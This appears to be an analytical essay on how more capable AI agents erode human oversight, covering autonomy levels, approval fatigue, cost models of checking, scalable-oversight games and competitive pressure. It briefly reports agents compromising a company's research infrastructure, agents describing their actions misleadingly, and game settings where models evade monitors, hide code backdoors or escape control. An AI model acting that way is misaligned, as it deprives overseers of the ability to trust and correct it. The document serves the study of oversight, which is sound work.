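# How advancing AI capabilities change the human role in deployment and oversight

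## Human roles around an AI system, and the feedback loop in question

Human oversight of AI means noticing and correcting what an AI system does wrong. The amount of this work that people do has changed quickly, and the change is easiest to see in software. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. Early in 2025, a programmer might have used a coding agent to repair a fault in an online shop. Before each command, the agent stopped and showed her a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse the command, so she had to stay at her computer. Late in 2026, she describes the fault, leaves the agent running for the afternoon and comes back to a finished repair, without anyone having read the commands it ran.

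The agent has saved its user an afternoon of work, but it is less clear whether she can still catch its mistakes. If she loses that ability, the next agents may also be harder to check.

### Needed, given, and needed for safety

Human involvement means any part a person plays while an AI system works: instructing it, helping it, approving its actions, interrupting or reviewing. Human oversight is the portion of this that serves to detect and correct errors. Arguments about involvement often slide between three quantities:

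- the involvement a system needs in order to succeed at its task;
- the involvement people actually give it;
- the involvement it would take to keep the system safe.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, reports that over roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The two figures don't show a trend, since the tasks differ in length and the earlier figure leaves out failures. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent needed help, because researchers presumably step in sometimes when the agent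 would have succeeded without them.

OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, if all the researchers did nothing but watch, each following one agent at a time, they would see about a third of the agents' activity as it happened.

Neither number measures how much human involvement safety requires. Suppose an agent's rate of harmful errors falls from one task in fifty to one in five hundred, while its user goes from giving it ten tasks a week to two hundred. Harmful errors then rise from 0.2 a week to 0.4, even though the agent is ten times more reliable. If the user has also given it access to the payment system, each error can do more damage. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a system needs and the oversight people achieve, and it can widen while the agent improves.

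*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs misses many errors, and that testers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions a system built for flexibility might take. It concludes that someone has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

### Where the person stands

The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a loop of machine decisions. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches and can step in. A person out of the loop learns of the result afterwards, or never. The programmer of early 2025 was in the loop. If she had let the commands run while watching the screen, ready to stop them, she would have been on the loop, but only if she could react before a bad command did its damage, which is hard with file deletion.

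Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to several traditions: in aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in debates about autonomous weapons the human authorises an action, and in machine learning the human gives feedback from which a model learns. Today's agents combine the three, so a single click on "approve" can serve as a safety check, authorise an action and provide training data. Research on automation adds a psychological sense, in which people fall out of the loop when they lose track of what the system is doing, even if they still have a formal role in it.

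These labels apply to single actions. For whole tasks, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The paper illustrates them with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. Operator: the user plans and drives the work, and the agent suggests search queries or completes code.
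2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work. The user answers its questions, comments, and can pause it or request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the user consents or refuses when the agent stops for a decision.
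5. Observer: the user watches.

The approver role is the second-highest level on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, though its name suggests strict human control. They rate autonomy by how often the agent has to stop, so an agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, however capable it is.

That follows from their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers have built an agent to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent can pause for feedback at every stage, and a weak one can run unattended on simple, well-defined work. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as depending partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

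Feng and colleagues grant that capability may influence an agent's autonomy but argue that it need not determine it. If they are right, no increase in capability removes a person from the loop by itself. Somebody has to change a setting, redesign a product or stop reading the prompts. Developers may not be free to choose in practice, however, because one whose agent stops every minute competes with others whose agents don't. The framework also allows the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent could consult its user constantly, and therefore have a low level of autonomy, with no human involved.

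### What makes oversight meaningful

Assigning a person to oversee an AI system does not ensure that they can do so effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that an overseer must meet. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, including staying attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. They use "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms.

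The programmer is still using permission prompts when the agent asks to run a script that clears abandoned shopping carts. Because of a bug, the script will also delete paid orders waiting to ship. She clicks "approve". This could have happened in at least four ways.

- She lacked causal power. Had she refused, the agent could have made the same deletion by another route that triggers no prompt. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option.
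- She lacked epistemic access, because the prompt displayed the script's name and not its contents.
- She lacked self-control. The contents were on the screen and she would have understood them, but this was the ninetieth prompt of the day and her attention had gone. Mitchell and colleagues describe this state among users of agents as "approval fatigue".
- She lacked fitting intentions. She read the script, had a doubt, and approved it anyway because the repair was due at five.

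The log shows the same click in each case. A remedy for one failure can fail to help with another, or make it worse. For example, a prompt that displays the whole script helps a programmer who lacked information but further tires one who had stopped reading. The last failure is almost inherent in using an agent, because the user is usually also the overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and check the selection system for unfairness.

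The conditions also affect one another. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than overseers who had one. These are self-reports, so they don't establish that overseers without a meaningful choice detect fewer errors, but they do suggest that a fake approval button does harm beyond depriving the overseer of a veto.

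If greater capability weakens human oversight, it does so by reducing the overseer's attention. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for the overseer to turn to other tasks. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job and recommends stimulating work. A better agent makes such work harder to provide because it leaves fewer errors to find.

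Sterz and colleagues report the sceptical reply that companies often install an AI system because people make too many mistakes at a task, and then appoint the same people to catch the system's mistakes. The research they review is mixed, and includes cases of operators catching automated errors. Their definition can't settle the dispute, because it describes what an effective overseer must have, which can be met to different degrees, but doesn't specify how much is enough in a given setting.

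### How fast capability has grown

The most widely cited measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t. In its simplest form the curve is

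P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, and h is the model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is roughly 32-fold, or five doublings in about twenty months.

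The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier to achieve than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

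For oversight, the measure has more serious limits. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent takes 27 hours to do a task or can safely run alone for that long, and METR warns against reading it as a duration of autonomous action. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The headline figure is also for a 50% success rate, while an overseer worries about rare failures. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% reliability because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

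AI progress is also uneven across tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two results from tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checking another agent's work can also call for judgement, so agents may become good at doing a task before they become equally good at reviewing it.

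### The four links

The worry about all this is that the changes feed one another. The proposed feedback loop has four links:

1. As AI systems become more capable, they need less human help to finish a task.
2. People and firms respond by withdrawing supervision.
3. With less practice, attention and knowledge of the work, people become less able to oversee it.
4. Weakened oversight affects how developers train and build the next systems and how firms deploy them, and this leads to further withdrawal.

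Mitchell and colleagues defend much of link 3 under the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe a potential version of link 4, in which poor oversight feeds back into the models through training. Their position paper argues that such a loop should worry developers, but it does not settle how large the effect is.

Each link is an empirical claim that can fail independently of the others. Link 1 fails if people hand over harder tasks as fast as agents improve, so each task still needs as much help as before. Link 2 fails where a firm keeps its approval steps regardless of capability, perhaps because a law such as the EU AI Act requires it to. Link 3 fails if overseers who check less often check better, or if an automated reviewer, an AI model that examines another model's work, catches what they miss. Link 4 can even reverse. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had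 compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it under tighter restrictions.

If links 1 to 3 hold but link 4 does not, oversight weakens only while capability grows. If link 4 also holds, the loop closes, and withdrawal should continue even when capability stays constant. Let g be the further withdrawal that one unit of withdrawal causes after a complete turn through links 3, 4 and 2. If g is constant, each initial unit leads to a total withdrawal of 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below one and grows without limit when g is one or more. At g = 0.5, total withdrawal levels off at twice the original amount. Because g is the product of the strengths of those links, a single link near zero nearly stops the cycle unless the others are extremely strong.

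## Models of how much checking is worth doing as AI improves

People may stop supervising an AI agent for the sensible reason that checking its work is no longer worth the effort. Simple models show when that happens and how that point shifts as agents improve. They mostly concern links 2 and 3 of the loop, the withdrawal of supervision and the decline of the overseer. Because the models contain little data, they can only show what would have to be true for each link to hold.

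### What a single check is worth

Take one action that an agent proposes, such as running a script. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of checking. A check pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful, that a harmful action costs $2,000, and that a check takes a minute of a programmer's time, worth $1. A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions saves an average of $1.20 per check, which is more than the check costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves only $0.27, so the company would do better to skip the check. The 13.6% is how often paid testers stopped a dangerous command, as reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The other numbers are invented.

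With these numbers, a reviewer must catch at least half of all harmful actions for her checks to be worth their cost. So anything that makes people worse at checking also makes it more reasonable to stop asking them to check. A more reliable agent also makes checks less worthwhile. If p halves to 0.05%, the reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions saves only $0.60 per check, less than the check costs, and even a perfect reviewer only breaks even.

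Together, the two effects can keep a company from resuming checks once it has stopped. Suppose the company stops checking when p halves. A year later it moves the agent to riskier work, which raises p back to 0.1%, but by then its reviewers are out of practice and catch only 40% of errors. A check now saves $0.80, which is less than it costs, so the company still skips it, even though checking was worthwhile at the same p before it stopped. To restore the reviewers' skill, the company would have to run checks at a loss for a while.

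Some evidence suggests that people respond to these quantities as the formula predicts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of overreliance in which participants engaged more with an AI system's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. But reviewers act on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge what the AI can do and set their effort accordingly, so a better AI system does not always produce a better joint result.

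The formula also treats the company and the reviewer as one person. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) separates them. In its model, a worker decides how much of a task to delegate to AI and how hard to verify the output, and weighs only her own gains and losses. In the paper's worked example, the employer loses twice as much as she does when a task fails. Verification is worthwhile for her when the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that her effort reveals the error, times her gain from redoing the task, outweighs the effort. This is the inequality above in another form. With the paper's illustrative functions, the skill she needs before any verification is worthwhile is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. If that rate falls from 35% to 5%, the required skill rises sevenfold.

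The model's other main result is that behaviour can change suddenly. The worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her ability or the AI's can switch her from one to the other. Workers who verify well become more valuable to their employer. Others rationally delegate too much and become less valuable, even though the model assumes no one is lazy or biased.

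The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying reviewers to stay vigilant gets more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. This can happen, for example, when the employer can't see whether the reviewer is paying attention and so pays her a bonus whenever an action turns out harmless. With the invented numbers, an attentive reviewer raises the share of harmless outcomes from 99.9% to 99.96%. To make a $1 check worth her while, the bonus would have to be at least $1,667, and she would collect it on nearly every action whether or not she looked. If the agent's error rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the bonus would have to be ten times as large.

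According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company might instead delay the better AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The company could also find another way to observe reviewers' effort. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, and the company could pay reviewers for the ones they catch.

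A company can also check selectively. Suppose that 5% of the agent's actions carry 90% of the risk, and that the reviewer can tell which ones they are. Checking one of these saves $21.60, compared with about $0.13 for any other action. By checking only the risky 5%, the company gets 90% of the benefit of checking everything for 5% of the cost. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports similar advice to automate decisions where the AI's confidence is high and send people the harder ones. Anthropic likewise has an automated reviewer judge routine commands but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Selective checking is probably the best reply to the claim that improvement makes human checks worthless, though it fails where harmful actions look routine.

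### More actions, fewer errors in each

Harm can grow even as an agent becomes more reliable, as it did when the programmer gave hers twenty times as many tasks, and the same can happen when a company stops checking an agent's work. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 1% of them harmful, and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, so five get through. A later agent takes a million actions, 0.01% of them harmful, and nobody checks them, so 100 harmful actions get through. Although the later agent is a hundred times more reliable, it does twenty times as much damage.

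The later agent can still be worth using despite causing more total harm, because its benefits have grown too. If each action produces $20 of value and each harm costs $2,000, the early agent's 1,000 actions produce $20,000 of value and its 5 harms cost $10,000. The later agent's million actions produce $20 million and its 100 harms cost $200,000, or 1% of the value. Total harm still matters when the benefits can't make up for it, for instance because the harm is irreversible or falls on people who gain nothing from the agent. It also matters whether the harms are independent, because if the million actions come from copies of one model, a single fault may cause all 100 harms at once.

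Total harm doesn't have to rise. If the later agent's error rate had fallen to 0.0005%, only five harms would have got through, the same as before, without any human effort. Whether error rates fall faster than volume grows is an empirical question whose answer will differ between kinds of work.

One reason for doubt is that people give better agents longer tasks. METR's time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate per step, that success rate implies an average of about 0.7 such errors per task, whether the horizon is one hour or 27 hours. A user who always assigned tasks at the agent's horizon would therefore see no fall in failures per task, even as each step became more reliable. But users can assign much shorter tasks, and a failed task may not harm anyone.

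### The operator's remaining work

In the models so far, the reviewer's skill is either fixed or falls for unexplained reasons. The classic account of why it falls is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

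Taking over from an automated process requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. An experienced operator may lose this skill after watching the automation for long enough. She then can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from her own control. Yet she needs to be more skilled than average, because something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over.

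The operator's knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to step in during an emergency can't do this. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

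Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also anticipated the sceptics' point about appointing people to check a machine that outperforms them. The operator can only judge whether the machine's decisions look acceptable, which she called "an impossible task".

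Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. In the inequality, d falls as p falls, and the training needed to keep d up adds to c.

Bainbridge's paper argues from scattered studies and doesn't measure the size of these effects. Some of the effects also depend on the machine. Where shutting a process down is simple and inexpensive, she recommends doing it automatically, which removes much of the need for a skilled takeover. An agent that edits a copy of a company's code can usually be stopped, unlike an aircraft in flight. The difficulty of monitoring therefore applies to AI agents more fully than the difficulty of taking over.

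Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turn the argument into a formal model. An organisation has an automated checker, which sometimes fails, and human reviewers, whose skill decays unless the organisation pays for practice. While the checker works, skilled reviewers catch some errors it misses, but a better checker misses fewer, so the organisation pays for less practice. In a numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the weakest checker detects 86.8%. When the checker first goes down, these rates fall to 21.5% and 75.0%. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods, because the organisation with the best checker starts retraining at once.

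The organisation's managers foresee all this and choose it because the better checker lowers their expected costs. At those figures, it also finds more errors overall if it works more than about 81% of the time, even if every moment of an outage is as bad as the first. But failures may come when they matter most. Keeping enough skill to detect half of all errors during any outage would raise the organisation's costs by about 15% with the best checker and wouldn't raise them with the two weaker ones. Retraining later doesn't help until it takes effect. If that takes four periods and skill decays by 10% a period, the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs.

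These results depend on the assumption that a good checker substitutes for human skill. Gan and Gan note that some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, and that regulators can require practice. For example, an American reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence.

Mitchell and colleagues restate Bainbridge's argument for AI agents and strengthen it in some respects. The operators Bainbridge described had once run the plant by hand, but a person who learns a job with an agent may never acquire the skill to judge its work. An agent also produces plans, explanations and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and sometimes describes its own actions misleadingly. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.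 On this account, the job itself causes approval fatigue and loss of skill.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that these help but argues that using them takes the same attention that has already worn down, and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned systems won't need watching. The paper replies that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human approval may itself go wrong when the approvers are tired.

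The reply about adaptation is the weakest of these. It cites self-reports and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and neither measures how well people catch an agent's errors. The reply about explanations depends on how people use explanations, which varies with the design.

### The oversight gap in AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, so weak oversight there could affect every later model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of this research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They distinguish between the oversight the process needs (demand), the oversight a company is able to provide (capacity), and the oversight it achieves. Automation could narrow or widen what they call the oversight gap.

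| | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | AI does routine coding and experiments, which frees people to oversee. | Companies employ fewer researchers, or researchers spend the free time making models more capable. |
| Understanding | Agents leave logs and written reasoning, so their work is easier to audit than a person's. | Results may use unfamiliar mathematics, and researchers lose hands-on knowledge of the code. |
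| Control | AI speeds up the development of oversight tools, and companies can monitor agents continuously in a way people wouldn't accept. | Faster progress leaves less time for careful decisions, and a handful of people may end up making them. |
| Errors and stakes | More capable systems may make fewer errors than people. | Systems may make more errors, for instance because someone has tampered with their training data. They also produce more work to review, and each decision can lead to a larger jump in capability. |

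Most ways to narrow the gap add capacity, but Chan and colleagues point out that capacity doesn't guarantee oversight. A company may have the tools and the people but decide that using them costs too much. The check that isn't worth doing is a small example of this. The gap at such a company could grow even as its capacity grows.

The definition doesn't specify how much oversight is enough. Chan and colleagues discuss only what would raise or lower demand for oversight, because actors differ in how they trade safety against speed. In the simple model, these actors disagree about L, so a company that counts only its own losses will see a smaller gap than a government that counts everyone's. The paper proposes metrics for tracking these changes but leaves open the direction of the overall effect.

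### Weak overseers and strong systems

Many proposals for closing the gap have AI systems oversee other AI systems. The systems that a developer already trusts will usually be weaker than its newest one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They rate the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance of winning depends only on the difference in ratings:

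P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

with G and H the two players' ratings at the game. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

A model's ability to oversee other models or evade oversight can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and had the models play four games to get separate ratings as Guard (the overseer) and Houdini (the evader). They propose that a game rating stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. The slopes of the Guard and Houdini lines then determine whether overseers keep up.

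The Guards gained more from general ability than the Houdinis did in three of the games: Mafia, where villagers look for a killer among them; Debate, where a judge decides which of two debaters is right; and Wargames, where a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code, where the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

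A developer could also oversee a much stronger system in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. A single stage succeeds 50% of the time against a system 400 points more able. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal stages, the overall success rate falls to 56%, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller steps.

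Engels and colleagues estimate from the slopes they measured that the best arrangement at a 400-point gap succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses wins half the time.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, the researchers instructed the Houdinis to misbehave instead of training them to, and the calculation assumes that the stages are independent. No people took part, but the framework supports a cautious inference about human overseers. A person's ability doesn't rise with each model release, so unaided human oversight resembles a Guard with a fixed rating facing Houdinis that keep improving, except on tasks where extra ability stops helping.

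AI reviewers can still be very useful when they are no weaker than the system they check. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities with no human help and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. His concern is that a model which checks code may share the blind spots of the model which wrote it. For each task x, let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. If the two err independently on any given task, the share of tasks from which a flaw escapes is

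average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

People who rely on a second checker often multiply the builder's average flaw rate by the checker's average miss rate and ignore the covariance between them. Suppose the builder introduces flaws in 1% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of flaws on average. With no covariance, flaws would escape in 0.1% of tasks. But if all the flaws occur in the hardest tenth of tasks, and the checker misses everything there and nothing elsewhere, the averages are the same but every flaw escapes, so the rate is 1%.

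Ghanem cites measurements by Goel and colleagues suggesting that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, though nobody has directly tested whether the systems that build, defend and attack fail together. A company can reduce the overlap by using different models, conventional analysis software or formal proof, each of which helps only with the kinds of fault it covers. Ghanem doesn't think a person has to supply the independent judgement in every case, but he thinks only people should decide what the system ought to do, be accountable for it, and have the power to halt it.

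Effective automated review further lowers the value of human checks. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment. A reviewer that good would cut the risk reaching a person from 0.1% to 0.011%, and a person who caught 60% of what remained would save about 13 cents per check. Most companies would drop the human check, and they would be right to unless the automated reviewer's misses were unusually costly. But they would also end up with the weak reserve of skill that Gan and Gan describe.

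### Competition between firms

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive as AI gets better and faster at making decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains the same pressure through two costs. Computing power and accumulated knowledge drive down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls more slowly. Firms then deploy unverified work, and hidden risks accumulate.

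Having people check less may raise productivity considerably. According to Anthropic, business users who let its automated reviewer replace permission prompts submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But these users chose to switch, so they may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

The argument that competition will drive out checks worth doing assumes that part of the loss falls on someone else or arrives too late to affect the company's decision. Its proponents don't always state this premise. Competition pushes a company to drop a check only if the check costs the company more than it saves the company. If a $1 check saves the company $1.20, a rival that skips it loses money. But if the company bears only a quarter of the $2,000 loss, the check saves it only 30 cents, and it will drop the check even though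 society as a whole would gain from keeping it.

Delay has a similar effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two AI companies race over an expected nine rounds. In each round, a company chooses either safe development, which advances it by 1, or unsafe development, which advances it by 1.5. The unsafe choice gives a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does, but it carries a risk that builds up over the race and can wipe out the company's entire payoff at the end. The company bears that loss itself, so unsafe development is a mistake if the final risk is high enough, but the results of the earlier rounds don't show this.

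Market structure may also matter. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. It finds that no firm can afford to hold back, and that the problem is worst in fragmented industries rather than among dominant companies. If the same holds for oversight, a leading AI developer can more easily keep slow checks than the thousands of small firms that use its agents.

If the law makes the company pay the full $2,000, the check is worth $1.20 to it again. Customers can also reward caution. Gan and Gan cite a model by Bauer in which experts signal their competence to clients by keeping their own skills and facing liability for failures. But a company with $1 million in assets stands to lose no more from a $100 million disaster than from a $1 million one, and customers can't reward care they can't observe. Even when the company bears the whole loss, a reviewer who catches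 only 13.6% of harmful actions saves it 27 cents per check, so strict liability may lead firms to replace human reviewers with automated ones.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the competition argument to society as a whole. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them, for example by voting and buying things, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, that need disappears, and people's votes and purchases also have less influence. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens.

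Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual safeguards may fail together. A government could tax AI companies and distribute the money, for instance, but its citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Laws that require human oversight would probably work only temporarily, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that accept the loss may fall behind those that don't. The paper also describes an early form of skill loss, in which people stop training for a task once they expect AI to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely.

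The paper's claim is separate from the feedback loop. Humanity could lose influence in the way the paper describes even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked and people caught every error. The feedback loop could also weaken oversight of software without causing that loss of influence.

The argument is qualitative, and its pessimism about regulation is open to challenge. Regulators still require reactor operators and airline pilots to practice, even though it costs money. But accidents in those industries are conspicuous, and every domestic competitor faces the same requirement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point, the assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment that technological progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled while firms and states still needed people for much of their work, the pressure to replace them would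 eventually level off.

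## Experiments on people who review AI work

In the models above, the value of a human check depends on the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. Several experiments published in 2026 measured that share. They are relevant to link 3 of the loop, the claim that people get worse at overseeing AI systems as they do less of the work themselves. But most lasted a single session, so they measure how well people oversee AI now and can't detect a decline over months.

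### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

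The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue may explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain most of the misses, since testers who had barely started still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The two figures also come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more careless testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in that group or whether it chose the timing of the command at random.

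The automated reviewer let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of these, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Using both would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the automated reviewer had missed commands independently, detection would have reached 90.5%. Ghanem worries about AI systems that share blind spots, and here people and an AI system appear to share some. With the invented costs from the previous section, a person who caught 5% of what the automated reviewer missed would save about one cent per check.

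The figure for human reviewers is hard to apply outside the experiment. The code belonged to no one the testers knew, and they had nothing to lose if the agent wrecked it, so they gained little from reading carefully. A programmer with access to her employer's customer database might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, and in real use Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts.

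The comparison is also biased towards the automated reviewer, because Anthropic designed it to block destructive and irreversible commands, while nobody told the human testers to look for them. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment. Anthropic hasn't published the dangerous commands either, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

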